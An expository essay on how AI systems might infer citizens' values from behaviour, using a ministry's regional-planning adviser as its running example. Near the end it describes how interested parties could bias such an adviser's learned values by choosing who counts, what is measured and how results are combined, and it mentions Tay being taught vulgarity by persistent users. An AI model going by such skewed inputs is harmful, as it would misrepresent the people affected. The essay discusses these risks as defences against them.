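To choose between such explanations, a program needs assumptions about how people reason. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as choosing reasonably well. The logit and maximum-entropy models assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which rules out explanations in which people choose perversely or merely out of habit. Evans and colleagues assume that people's errors come from false beliefs, hyperbolic discounting or random noise. A designer could also treat regret as a sign of a mistake, so that the program doesn't infer that a smoker who wishes she had quit wants to smoke.

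In practice, designers supply most of these assumptions when they choose a model, often without describing them as judgments about human reason. Designers could instead take the assumptions from other people, as Evans and colleagues partly do when they use human judges as their standard. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and that these judgments often agree. People must therefore share assumptions they could not have learned from watching behaviour alone.

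The agreement has limits, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, which they also cite, people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Two programs could therefore infer different values from the same records if they learned to recognize mistakes from different groups of judges.

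Information about how a person reached a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand and calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. If an observer could see that she had worked from the cards and not from Bob's manner, the first explanation would be more likely. But the observer would have to interpret her thoughts correctly, which requires further assumptions. The ministry could ask movers what they knew about a town and which alternatives they considered.

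Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is". The proposal openly starts from one value judgment, but inferring values from conduct requires a second, about what counts as choosing well. A ministry that wants to defend its adviser's conclusions should state both.

### Learning what groups value

Some recent algorithms reduce the ambiguity by using more than behavioural data. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), a program learns what each value means in a particular setting and sorts people into groups that give the values similar weights. It learns from comparisons in which each person reports which of two options serves a given value better and which one she prefers overall. The team tried the program on real data about choices between train routes.

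In the ministry's region, such a program could learn how well different towns serve equality, prosperity and family life, then find one group of citizens who care most about equality and another who care most about prosperity. It would assume that both groups mean nearly the same thing by "equality". That may be false, since some people want the poor to have more while others want a smaller gap between rich and poor.

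A later version handles sequences of decisions. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two simulated societies. In one, 15 firefighters balanced professional practice against saving lives at all costs. In the other, 28 drivers balanced reaching their destination against safety and comfort.

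| Measured on comparisons not used in training | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preferences predicted correctly | 97% | 91% |
| Comparisons on a single value predicted correctly | 95 to 97%, depending on the value | 75 to 89%, depending on the value |
| Different sets of weights in the simulated society | 5 | 14 |
| Groups the program found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |

The lowest figure, 75 per cent, was for comfort. The program predicted the drivers' overall preferences well but was wrong about comfort in a quarter of comparisons. The equivalent for the ministry would be a system that correctly predicts which towns people prefer but gets wrong what they mean by equality.

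The results are also easier to achieve in a simulation than with real people. The simulated agents' preferences were weighted sums of the values, as the program assumed, so the test shows that the program can recover values when its assumptions are true. The program also doesn't rely on behaviour alone. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that learning values only from what people do is risky, because the program may identify the best behaviour but be unable to rank the rest.

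Related work still uses recorded behaviour for part of the task. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) simulated route choices on a road network inspired by Shanghai's. In this simulation, correlations between the values made an agent's priorities harder to learn.

### Choosing between replies and between lives

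Most chatbots learn from a simpler signal, people's choices between two replies. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined the explanations people gave for such choices in PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. They looked only at conversations meant to concern values or controversial subjects, and used a language model to sort the explanations.

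Only 11.4 per cent of the explanations cited agreement with the person's values, while 55.7 per cent cited helpfulness, 29.5 per cent factual accuracy and 17.4 per cent fluency. Many explanations gave more than one reason. The researchers also divided the pairs of replies into four equal groups by how much their expressed values differed. In the group with the greatest difference, 10.4 per cent of explanations mentioned values.

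People don't always know why they choose as they do, so values may have influenced more choices than these figures suggest. Even so, readers might choose a clear, accurate reply in favour of the growth plan over a muddled one in favour of levelling, whatever they thought of equality, and a chatbot trained on such choices could learn the wrong thing about their values. People can also agree on an answer because of different values. Yao and colleagues describe two people who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The one from Singapore was concerned about accuracy, and the one from China about public safety and social order.

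Another approach is to ask a language model what people want instead of observing individuals. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including many judgments about good and bad lives. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, a working paper by Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (May 2026), compared the choices of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with those of about 2,900 Americans. Both repeatedly chose between two life stories, which varied in income, length of life, hardship at work and other features. The researchers ran the model before publishing the human results, so it could not have copied them.

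Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same story about 61 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about 66 per cent of the time when it answered directly, and 68 per cent when it reasoned first. Part of its advantage came from being more consistent, as it usually repeated its choice when it saw a pair again, whereas people did so only 74 per cent of the time. After adjusting for this and for differences between people, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model picked the majority's true preference in 86 to 92 per cent of pairs.

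The system was less reliable about trade-offs. When it answered directly, the amounts of income it would exchange for a longer life or for less hardship at work were within 50 per cent of the human figures. When it reasoned first, the gaps were between 50 and 150 per cent, although reasoning had improved its predictions of individual choices. Its direct answers also depended on which story came first, an effect about five times as strong as in people and in the opposite direction. An adviser that always listed the levelling plan first could therefore mistake this order effect for a view about equality.

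The human choices were hypothetical, so the experiment tests how well a language model predicts stated preferences. Telling the model about each respondent's age, family and attitudes did not meaningfully improve its predictions, so the model is a poor guide to how groups of citizens differ. The stories didn't vary inequality, but the ministry could write some that did and put them to a language model cheaply. If people's true figure were 700 a year per Gini point, an answer within 50 per cent of it could be anything from 350 to 1,050, so the adviser could recommend either plan.

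## When people deny the value they act on

Suppose a learning system analyses the moves of thousands of households and infers that one man values equality, because he has moved twice, each time to a town with smaller income gaps. When an interviewer asks, he says he doesn't care about equality. The inference may be wrong, his answer may be wrong, or the two may be about different things. The ministry's adviser needs to determine which is the case before it counts him in favour of the levelling plan.

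### What could explain the denial

He may have moved for another reason, such as better work or a cheaper flat. The adviser could ask him which of the towns he considered had the smallest income gaps. If he has no idea, he probably didn't move for equality. And if he twice passed over a more equal town for one with a better-paid job, the job explains his moves better than equality does.

Or he may know that he cares about equality and prefer not to say so. Perhaps his colleagues treat such talk as envy, or he expects higher taxes if enough people say yes. If so, he will probably answer differently when his answers are anonymous.

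He may also be sincere but mistaken about himself, like the shoppers who favoured the right-hand stockings without knowing that position mattered. The adviser could test this by giving him a choice experiment on imaginary towns. If he keeps picking the more equal town but says, even in complete privacy, that he ignored inequality, he probably doesn't know his own motive.

Sometimes a person's words and actions don't conflict. A man can enjoy living among people with incomes like his own and think that governments should not create such places. He would choose an equal town for himself but vote against a tax that redistributes income. The ministry is asking about public policy, so his answer is better evidence than where he chooses to live.

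Finally, he may act against his own judgment. Suppose he thinks an ambitious person should live in the capital among the very rich, but each time he moves, he gives in to the comfort of a place where nobody outshines him. Regret after each move would support this explanation, as would attempts to stop himself, such as signing a long lease in the capital.

### How much a denial should count

Before running any of these tests, the adviser can calculate how far the denial alone should change its estimate. Suppose the man's behaviour makes it 70 per cent likely that he values equality. Then among 1,000 men with the same record, 700 hold the value and 300 don't. Suppose also that 30 per cent of holders and 80 per cent of non-holders would deny it. That makes 210 holders and 240 non-holders who deny it, so the probability that a man who denies the value holds it is

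210 / (210 + 240) = 0.47

If 60 per cent of holders would deny it, 420 of them do, and the probability is

420 / (420 + 240) = 0.64

The same denial therefore lowers the probability from 70 per cent to 47 per cent in one case and to 64 per cent in the other, because its effect depends on how often holders deny the value compared with non-holders. If 80 per cent of both groups would deny it, the probability stays at 70 per cent. If the figure for non-holders stays at 80 per cent, the man is still more likely than not to hold the value whenever more than about 34 per cent of holders would deny it.

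How often people deny a value they act on varies with the value and the people around them. Few landlords who turn away foreign tenants admit it, so a landlord's denial should hardly sway someone who has seen his records. But a man whose friends admire concern for equality has little reason to deny that he cares about it, so his denial is stronger evidence.

To estimate how often people deny a value they hold, a researcher needs to count the people who hold it without relying on what they openly say. One method is to show half of a sample four statements and ask only how many they agree with, so nobody has to reveal a view on any single statement. The other half gets the same four plus "I would rather live where incomes are fairly equal". If the second group's average is 0.6 higher, about 60 per cent agree with the extra statement. If only 45 per cent agree when an interviewer asks outright,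 at least a quarter of those who hold the value deny it. The method detects people who hide the value, but not those who are unaware of it, because they would leave the statement out of their count too.

### Why moves can't define a preference

Some economists would say that a preference is just a pattern in a person's choices, so the man prefers equal towns whatever he says, and there is nothing to explain. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates this claim from two others that are also called revealed preference theory. One is Samuelson's programme of deriving the theory of demand from choices. The other is the rule that economists should use only choices as evidence.

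Most philosophers of economics reject the claim that preferences are patterns of choice, partly because choices also depend on beliefs. In an example Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes wasabi would make bad predictions about what Sam eats next. Hausman (2023) concludes in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that nobody can infer preferences from choices without information about beliefs. People may even choose an option they like less because they wrongly think the one they prefer is unavailable. The man may have preferred the unequal capital all along but assumed he would never find a flat there.

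A program can try to infer beliefs and goals together, as in the earlier example of the diner who may not know that a restaurant has closed. *MindZero* (2026) describes an assistant that does this, updating its estimates as it observes a person's actions. The exact calculation can be impractical because beliefs and goals can combine in infinitely many ways.

Hausman points out that defining preferences by choices also limits them to things a person can choose, though people have preferences about much else. In an example from *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Marty prefers that no hurricane strikes Puerto Rico, which he can't control. An ordinary citizen can't choose between the regional plans either, because the ministry picks one. If preferences were only patterns of choice, the man would have no preference between the plans. To infer from his moves which plan he prefers,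 the adviser must assume that he has some lasting attitude that bears on both.

Behaviour can mislead even when a person's beliefs are accurate. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Sen (1973) considered two prisoners who each want the shortest sentence for themselves but stay silent because they follow a moral rule. An observer would wrongly infer that each cares about the other's sentence. Similarly, the man may settle in modest towns because his religion tells him to live simply, although he would like the capital better.

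Thoma defends the behavioural view by pointing out how detailed preferences in economic models have to be. Someone who usually drinks coffee may choose tea to stay calm before an important meeting. A consistent ranking has to include "coffee on a day without an important meeting", and few people have such an attitude in mind when they order. Beck replies that a mental state can be real without being conscious or detailed, provided it plays the right part in causing behaviour. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences to electrons, which scientists accept as real although nobody observes them directly. Thoma may be right about economic models, which often need only to summarize choices, but the adviser needs more than a summary because it has to say what citizens value in a situation they have never faced.

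### Values people disown

If values are states that help to cause behaviour, a person might hold a value and sincerely reject it. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that this happens, using an example from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery. He has been taught that this is theft, so he sets out to report Jim. But when two armed men question him, he lies to protect his friend, then blames himself for being too weak to do right. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself and acts for that reason, although he couldn't put it into words.

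One could also read the scene as affection for a friend. If Huck acts only from affection, he might still report a stranger, but if he has begun to see enslaved people as persons, he should hesitate to do that too. The adviser could look for similar evidence across the man's life. Suppose he also left a firm because its managers earned fifty times as much as its cleaners, and shared an inheritance with a poorer cousin. Valuing equality would then explain more of his conduct than the local attractions of two towns. But the adviser knows only that the man has moved twice, whereas Twain's readers have Huck's own account of his thoughts.

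The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel questions whether a person must either have an attitude or lack it. On his account, having an attitude means tending to act, feel and think in a certain pattern, and a person may fit only part of it. He imagines Juliet, a university teacher who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is more surprised when a Black student says something clever than when other students do. In his view, it isn't quite right to say either that she believes this claim or that she doesn't.

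The man may be a similar mixture, comfortable in equal towns but bored by national statistics and hostile to redistribution. If so, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether he values equality, and the 47 per cent figure is misleading. The adviser would do better to record the situations in which he favours equality and check whether the levelling plan resembles any of them.

So far, the man's denial has counted only as evidence about him, but some philosophers think it also helps determine what he values. Richard Moran defends a version of this view in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). When someone asks a woman whether she wants to emigrate, she normally thinks about the other country and the life she would lead there, rather than searching her past behaviour for signs of a wish. Her answer expresses a decision, so an observer with better records of her behaviour can't simply correct it.

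Harry Frankfurt's example of an unwilling addict, from a 1971 paper, makes this view more plausible. The addict takes the drug every time but wishes he would act on his desire to abstain instead. An observer who concluded that he valued the drug would predict his behaviour correctly but ignore which desire he identifies with.

A person has authority over his values only when he answers sincerely, not when he hides a value from an interviewer. The man also can't settle whether inequality influenced his moves just by denying it, because that is a question about causes. But he can decide that equality is not one of his aims for the country. Since the ministry is choosing an aim for the country, it has a reason to respect his denial even if the evidence suggests that he likes equal towns.

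### Feeds that learn from clicks

Social media companies have to choose between showing users what they say they want and what their behavior suggests they want, and they mostly follow behavior. An engagement-based feed predicts which posts a user will share, reply to or linger over, and shows those first. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's feed with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each of these.

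Overall, participants rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the other set, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. Judged by time spent, the algorithm was giving users what they wanted, but participants' ratings of political tweets suggested otherwise. The differences in ratings are small, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

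Researchers have found a similar gap when they ask about values in general. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that, in a study of 715 users of X, posts that conflicted with a user's stated values were more likely to appear in the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let users choose which values their feeds should favour and reordered the posts accordingly. Across 188 feeds, the new order barely correlated with the engagement-based one. The average Kendall's tau was 0.06, which means that the two rankings put a pair of posts in the same order about 53 per cent of the time.

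Following what users say has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by users' answers, the selection became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents remained about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a larger pool might have contained more civil tweets from opponents.

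*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which what people say looks like a better guide than what they do. An audit of Facebook found that its feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of a different race in the United States, or from Muslim friends of Hindu users in India. Yet users said they valued these posts about as much as posts from friends in their own group. Facebook's friend suggestions didn't show the same bias. People choose friends more deliberately than they scroll, so the feed had probably learned from automatic reactions that users would reject.

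Kleinberg and colleagues call such cases inversion problems. The designer wants to know a mental state but has data only on behaviour, and so has to work backwards from behaviour. Their example is a smart pantry that restocks a kitchen according to what its owner eats. She buys only small bags of tortilla chips because she finishes whatever is in the house. The pantry orders bigger bags and accurately predicts that she will eat those too. More records of her eating would improve its predictions without revealing that she wants to eat less.

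One of their remedies is to compare actions that take different amounts of thought. Clicking on an article is almost automatic, but reading it to the end is more deliberate. If people often click on a certain kind of article and rarely finish it, clicks probably exaggerate how much they like it. They also suggest commenting as a more deliberate action, but a comment doesn't always show approval. According to Stanford University, X gives heavy weight to replies, and people often engage with posts because they disagree with them.

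Another remedy is to survey a small sample of people about what they want, learn how their behaviour relates to their answers, and apply the result to similar people. If the system still can't determine why people act as they do, it should keep several explanations open. The pantry could keep supplying fruit but treat the empty bags of chips as a sign of either enjoyment or weak self-control.

These findings apply only partly to moving house. A family usually plans a move for months and spends a lot of money on it, so a move is less likely than a click to be impulsive. But a platform may record hundreds of clicks by one person in a day, while a population register records only a few moves in a lifetime. The adviser therefore has little chance to compare the man's hasty choices with his considered ones.

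### When the measure is at fault

Words and conduct can also seem to conflict because the analyst has measured the wrong thing. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* using PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. The 1,396 participants first said how important qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity were to them, then scored 29,347 replies from 21 language models. The scores show whether people reward what they say they care about, though they are not revealed preferences in the strict sense.

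Chen and colleagues first measured seven qualities from the text. For example, they counted numbers and capitalized words as a sign that a reply was informative. By these measures, people who gave a quality high priority hardly rewarded it more than others did. The researchers then measured the same qualities by how other participants perceived the model that wrote the reply. This time, people gave higher scores to models that were strong on the qualities they prioritized. The average effect was about 0.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with less than 0.1 for the text measures. Part of the improvement may come from averaging many people's perceptions, which reduces noise.

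Length, which the survey hadn't asked about, was the quality most strongly linked to scores. A reply one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher. People's priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict how much weight they gave to length, but those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave it less weight.

The man may also understand "equality" differently from the adviser, who means a low Gini coefficient. He may be thinking of a political slogan or of identical pay for everyone. He could reject both and still like towns where the doctor's children and the bus driver's children go to the same school. The adviser would learn more by asking him about such concrete features than by asking whether he values equality.

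The experiment also shows how little can be learned about one person from a short record. Participants differed in lasting ways, particularly in how much weight they gave to length, but they had a median of only six conversations each. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of those conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Adding personal information improved predictions of which replies people would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better general model improved them by 1.11. With a record of only two moves, the adviser would have to base its initial 70 per cent mainly on other people with similar records.

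### Choosing a rule

A designer has to decide what the system should do when people's words and conduct conflict. The system could follow their conduct, follow their words, show them the inference and ask again, or withhold judgment. In the earlier example, 700 of the 1,000 men with the same record of moves value equality. Suppose that when the system shows the deniers their record, half of those who do value equality change their answer, and a tenth of those who don't also change theirs, to be agreeable. The table shows how many men each rule would misjudge.

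| Rule | If 30% of holders deny at first | If 60% of holders deny at first |
|---|---|---|
| Follow conduct | 300 | 300 |
| Follow words | 270 | 480 |
| Show the inference and ask again | 189 | 294 |
| Withhold judgment on those who deny | 60, with 450 undecided | 60, with 660 undecided |

In the first case, going by what people say is slightly more accurate than going by how they act, but in the second it is much less accurate. A designer who doesn't know how often people who hold a value deny it therefore can't tell which rule makes fewer mistakes.

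Asking again does better than both here, but the result depends on how easily people go along with a suggestion. If the probability that a man holds the value is 47 per cent, accepting the inference raises it to 81 per cent, and denying it again lowers it to 33 per cent. If 40 per cent of people who don't hold the value went along with the suggestion, his acceptance would raise the probability only to 52 per cent. This is a realistic concern. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected.

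The adviser could check for this by telling some men, truthfully, that both of their towns lie on a river. If they accept the river as a motive as readily as others accept equality, then a man's agreement is weak evidence that the suggested motive was his real one. A man may also change his mind after seeing his record and decide that equality matters to him. His second answer would then be good evidence of what he now supports, but not of why he moved.

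Withholding judgment leads to few errors about individuals, but it can distort the total. If the ministry left out everyone who denied the value, it would count all the remaining men as valuing equality, although the true share is 70 per cent. It could instead weight each man by the probability that he values equality. With the lower denial rate, that probability is 89 per cent for the 550 men who say they value it and 47 per cent for the 450 who deny it, which gives the correct total of about 700. The ministry wouldn't need to decide what any particular man values, but a personal assistant acting for one man does.

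Besides accuracy, it matters who benefits from the AI system's output. Baum's fast-driving environmentalist has a self-driving car, which has to travel at some speed. If it drives as fast as she does, she arrives sooner, but driving in line with her stated values would save energy, which benefits almost everyone else. In a study that Baum cites, energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how engineers programmed the car, which would add up to a very large difference across all the world's cars.

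Any rule for the car therefore favours either its passenger or everybody else. The designer could let the passenger choose the rule, but many people keep the default setting, just as more people become organ donors when they have to opt out. The designer could also try to work out what she would want after careful reflection, but would then have to decide what counts as careful and whether she should reflect alone or with others.

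The ministry's choice of rule could also determine which plan it adopts. Suppose the men who value equality would each give up 900 a year for one Gini point less inequality, and the others would give up nothing. The true average among the 1,000 men is 630, which favours the levelling plan. If 30 per cent of those who value equality deny it and the adviser goes by what the men say, it counts only 550 men and gets an average of 495. That is just below the 500 at which the plans tie, so it would recommend growth. The 495 figure understates what the men would pay, but the ministry could still defend using it by arguing that a citizen who rejects equality as a public aim is entitled to have that answer counted.

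## Whose choices count

The adviser compared the words and conduct of 1,000 men, all of whom had moved house. Most citizens don't move in a given year, and some can't. An adviser that learns from moves therefore gives some people more influence than others before anyone has chosen a rule for combining their values.

### Who moves and why

In the United States, 11.8 per cent of people changed homes in 2024, down from 15.4 per cent in 2010, according to GlobeSt.com's analysis of census data, *household mobility reaches record low in 2024* (2025). Half of the movers stayed in the same county. Only 2.1 per cent of people crossed a state line, so a study of moves between states would cover roughly one American in fifty each year. NewsBreak's *10 Coastal Counties Americans Are Leaving* puts the share of movers at 11.6 per cent in 2025. But CRE Daily's *Household Moves Surge To Highest Level Since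 2019* reports about 12.3 million household moves that year, the most since before the pandemic, so it isn't clear whether the decline has continued.

Few people seem to move because of inequality. The U.S. Census Bureau's *why people move* (2023) describes a survey that asks movers for their primary reason. Multifamily Dive reports that in the 2022 results, 14.4 per cent wanted a better or larger home, just over 11 per cent were setting up their own household, and 6 per cent had married, divorced or otherwise changed their marital status. But this question misses secondary reasons. Someone who moved for a job and then picked the more equal of two suburbs would count only as moving for work.

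### People who stay

In a population register, a family that loves its town looks the same as a family that can't afford to leave or a woman who stays to look after her father, because none of them has changed address.

Housing costs keep many people from moving, whatever their values. The Boston Fed (2025) notes that millions of American homeowners refinanced early in the pandemic, when interest rates were extraordinarily low. According to The MortgagePoint's *Household Mobility Falls to Record Low as ‘Lock-In’ Effect Persists* (2026), half of all outstanding mortgages still had rates below 4 per cent in late 2025, while new ones averaged 6.6 per cent over the year. An owner who replaced a $300,000 loan at 3.5 per cent with one at 6.6 per cent would pay about $9,300 more in interest in the first year. The movers in the two-town example valued a ten-point drop in the Gini coefficient at about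 $6,000 a year, which is less than that extra interest, so an owner with the same values would stay where a tenant might move.

The effect differs by age. Williams (2026) reports in *Household Mobility Hits All-Time Low, With Fears of ‘Entrenched’ Barriers* that the share of homeowners under 45 who moved in a year fell from around 14 per cent in 2021 to just under 10 per cent in 2024.

Tenants have no cheap mortgage to lose, but they also expect to move less than they used to. *Why Do Fewer Renters Expect to Move?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, uses a yearly survey to show that the average chance renters gave themselves of moving within three years fell from about 57 per cent in 2014 to 37 per cent in 2026. About 65 per cent would still prefer to own if they had the money, and that share has stayed between 65 and 74 per cent since 2015. Their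 estimate of their chance of ever owning a home changed more, falling from about 52 per cent in 2015 to 35 per cent in 2025. The survey can't prove that housing costs caused the decline in expected moves, but it gives little support for inferring from that decline that renters had grown fonder of their homes or otherwise changed what they wanted.

A randomized trial provides stronger evidence that staying can be a poor guide to preference. Bergman, Chetty and colleagues (2024), in *Creating Moves to Opportunity*, randomly chose some low-income families with housing vouchers and offered them information, money and personal help in finding a home in areas where poor children tend to do well later in life. Of the families offered this help, 53 per cent moved to such areas, compared with 15 per cent of the others. A second trial showed that the personal help accounted for most of the difference.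 Because the families were chosen at random, the two groups should have had the same values on average. But if $1,000 a year had the same weight as in the two-town example, an analyst who compared the groups' moves without knowing about the help would conclude that the first group valued these areas about $18,500 a year more than the second.

An analyst can partly correct for uneven mobility by giving more weight to movers from groups that move less, as long as someone in each group moves. If one in five well-off tenants moves each year but only one in twenty poor tenants does, the analyst can count each poor mover four times. This assumes that poor tenants who move have the same values as poor tenants who stay, which is doubtful because small changes in pay or rent lead only households already close to moving to move.

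### People who leave no record

Children move when their parents do. Baum notes that about a quarter of all people are under 15, and that excluding them can bias the result because the young hold different views on some subjects. Baum thinks excluding them may matter little if their parents are counted, since parents invest heavily in their children. But if a couple picks a rich suburb for its school, the adviser learns what they want for their child, not what kind of society the child would choose.

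Later generations will live in the towns that the ministry plans now, but they have no behaviour to observe. The ministry would have to choose somebody to speak for them. People who want to immigrate but can't get a visa or pay for the journey are also missing from the register. In Nikolova's data, most people who wanted to emigrate had no plans to go within a year.

Whether the ministry should count would-be immigrants depends on its rule for who has standing. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes two candidate rules from political philosophy. One gives standing to everyone subject to a decision, and the other to everyone affected by it. A nurse abroad who would move to the region under the levelling plan has standing only under the second rule. Children have standing under both, so a ministry that accepts either rule can't justify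 leaving them out just because they don't choose where they live.

### Filling in the missing views

A learning system could try to predict what the missing citizens would choose. Online consultations already face a similar problem, because participants vote on each other's proposals but nobody can read them all. In a consultation on the future of Europe, 54,421 people cast about 892,000 votes on 4,366 proposals, which is under 0.4 per cent of the possible votes. If a system filled in the rest, predictions would make up more than 99 per cent of the total.

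In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) tested whether predicted votes distort the picture of the group. They used 14 consultations, four of them new, which together had almost 90,000 participants, a million votes and 22 languages. The team hid some of the votes and had several kinds of program predict them. Some programs compared people with similar voting records, some compared the wording of proposals, and one was a language model, tested on only three consultations.

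Accuracy about individuals was a poor guide to accuracy about the group, explaining only 5 to 14 per cent of the variation in three measures of distortion. The most accurate program overall ranked fifth or sixth on all three. For example, if 80 of 100 people support a proposal and a program mislabels 25 supporters as opponents, it is right about 75 people, but its estimate of support falls to 55 per cent. If its 25 errors are spread evenly between the two sides, the estimate hardly changes.

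| What Lequeu and colleagues checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Does a proposal's predicted approval fit the votes people really cast? | No program managed this for more than 95 per cent of proposals in any consultation |
| How far off is approval in the worst-predicted group, such as an age group? | 21.7 percentage points on average for the best program |
| Do people who voted alike still form the same groups? | The best program scored 22.9, where 100 means identical groups |

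Some of this distortion may come from the tests. The first assumes that the people who voted on a proposal resemble those who didn't. If supporters were more likely to vote, a program could correctly predict lower approval among nonvoters and still fail the test. The 21.7 points come from three consultations, two of which had only about six votes per proposal. When a group has five votes, one wrong prediction changes its approval by 20 points. But small samples don't explain all of the distortion, because giving the programs more votes per person improved their accuracy without making approval rates more plausible.

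The ministry would have a harder task than Lequeu and colleagues, who could check their predictions against votes they had hidden. Nobody knows where a family that can't move would have gone, so the ministry couldn't check its predictions in the same way.

### How much each choice weighs

Even among movers, a simple count of moves gives more weight to people who move often. Suppose 20 of a town's 100 households move every year and the other 80 move once in ten years. Over the decade, the first 20 make 200 moves and the other 80 make 80, so a fifth of the households account for 71 per cent of the moves. If 30 per cent of the frequent movers' moves are to more equal places, compared with 70 per cent of the others', then only 41 per cent of all moves are to more equal places. The figure would be 62 per cent if each household counted equally. Baum describes the same fault in Tay, a Microsoft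 chatbot that learned from everyone who wrote to it. A small number of persistent users taught it to be vulgar.

House prices instead weight choices by money. Suppose three households with incomes of $20,000 would each pay $400 a year for a more equal town, and one household with an income of $200,000 would pay $2,000 a year to prevent it.

| Rule | For equality | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
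| Add dollars | $1,200 | $2,000 | Rejected by $800 |
| Count households | 3 | 1 | Accepted three to one |
| Add shares of income | 2% + 2% + 2% = 6% | 1% | Accepted by 5 points |

A serious argument for the dollar rule is that the rich household could pay each of the three poorer households $500 to give up the plan. They would prefer the money to a more equal town, and the rich household would still be $500 better off than under the plan. But the adviser's sum doesn't involve any such payment, so if the adviser rejects the plan, the poorer households get neither the equality nor the $500.

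Measuring in money is especially awkward when the question is about equality, because the existing distribution of income determines how much each person's view counts. Suppose the four households shared their total income equally, at $65,000 each, and would still give up the same percentages. The three would then pay $1,300 each for equality and the fourth would pay $650 against it, so equality would win by $3,250 under the dollar rule. Equality therefore loses under this rule when the town is unequal and wins once the town is equal, though nobody's priorities have changed.

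Adding shares of income avoids this, but it isn't neutral either. It treats a dollar as ten times as important to someone with a tenth of the income. In terms of α, the measure of inequality aversion that Layard and Oparina estimated, adding dollars corresponds to α = 0 and adding shares to α = 1. The two sides tie when

1,200 × 20,000^(−α) = 2,000 × 200,000^(−α)

which gives an α of about 0.22. Surveys that asked about redistribution found values between 0.1 and 0.5, so even they don't settle which side wins. The adviser needs to know how much inequality matters before it can add up people's views on how much inequality matters.

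Counting households removes income from the calculation but also ignores how much people care. The count would still be three to one if the poorer households were willing to pay only a dollar each for the plan and it would ruin the fourth. Some people also refuse to put any price on a principle. Baum points out that if two of them hold opposite principles, a system that measures strength of feeling may give both sides infinite weight. Capping the weight would misrepresent both people.

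Somebody has to choose among these rules. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the weights of different groups should be decided democratically, perhaps by a citizens' council with expert advice. That would be more open than leaving the choice to programmers, but somebody must first choose the council's members and voting rule.

### Changing the answer on purpose

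If an AI adviser's output affects taxes or land values, some people will try to influence what it learns. Baum (2024) describes how interested parties could alter who counts, what the system measures and how it combines the results. They could do this while designers are building the system or later, by changing the people it observes. The examples range from loaded survey questions to killing everyone who disagrees, after which a system that counts all living people would find unanimous support.

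Opponents of the levelling plan would have much milder methods available:

- **Who counts.** They could persuade the ministry to use only homeowners' moves, on the ground that sales leave better records than rentals.
- **What the adviser measures.** They could choose years in which equal towns had few homes available, so that few people moved there.
- **How it combines the results.** They could propose adding dollars, which many economists would accept as normal practice.

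Each proposal sounds reasonable, which makes the manipulation hard to detect. Baum warns that designers can choose a defensible method because it gives the answer they want. The ministry could make this harder by setting its rules before it sees any results, and by publishing what the adviser would recommend under the rules the ministry rejected.

Boundaries also affect measured inequality. When high earners move away from low earners, each town can look more equal even though the region is as unequal as before. Officials could produce the same effect by redrawing the line between two towns, without anyone moving or earning more.

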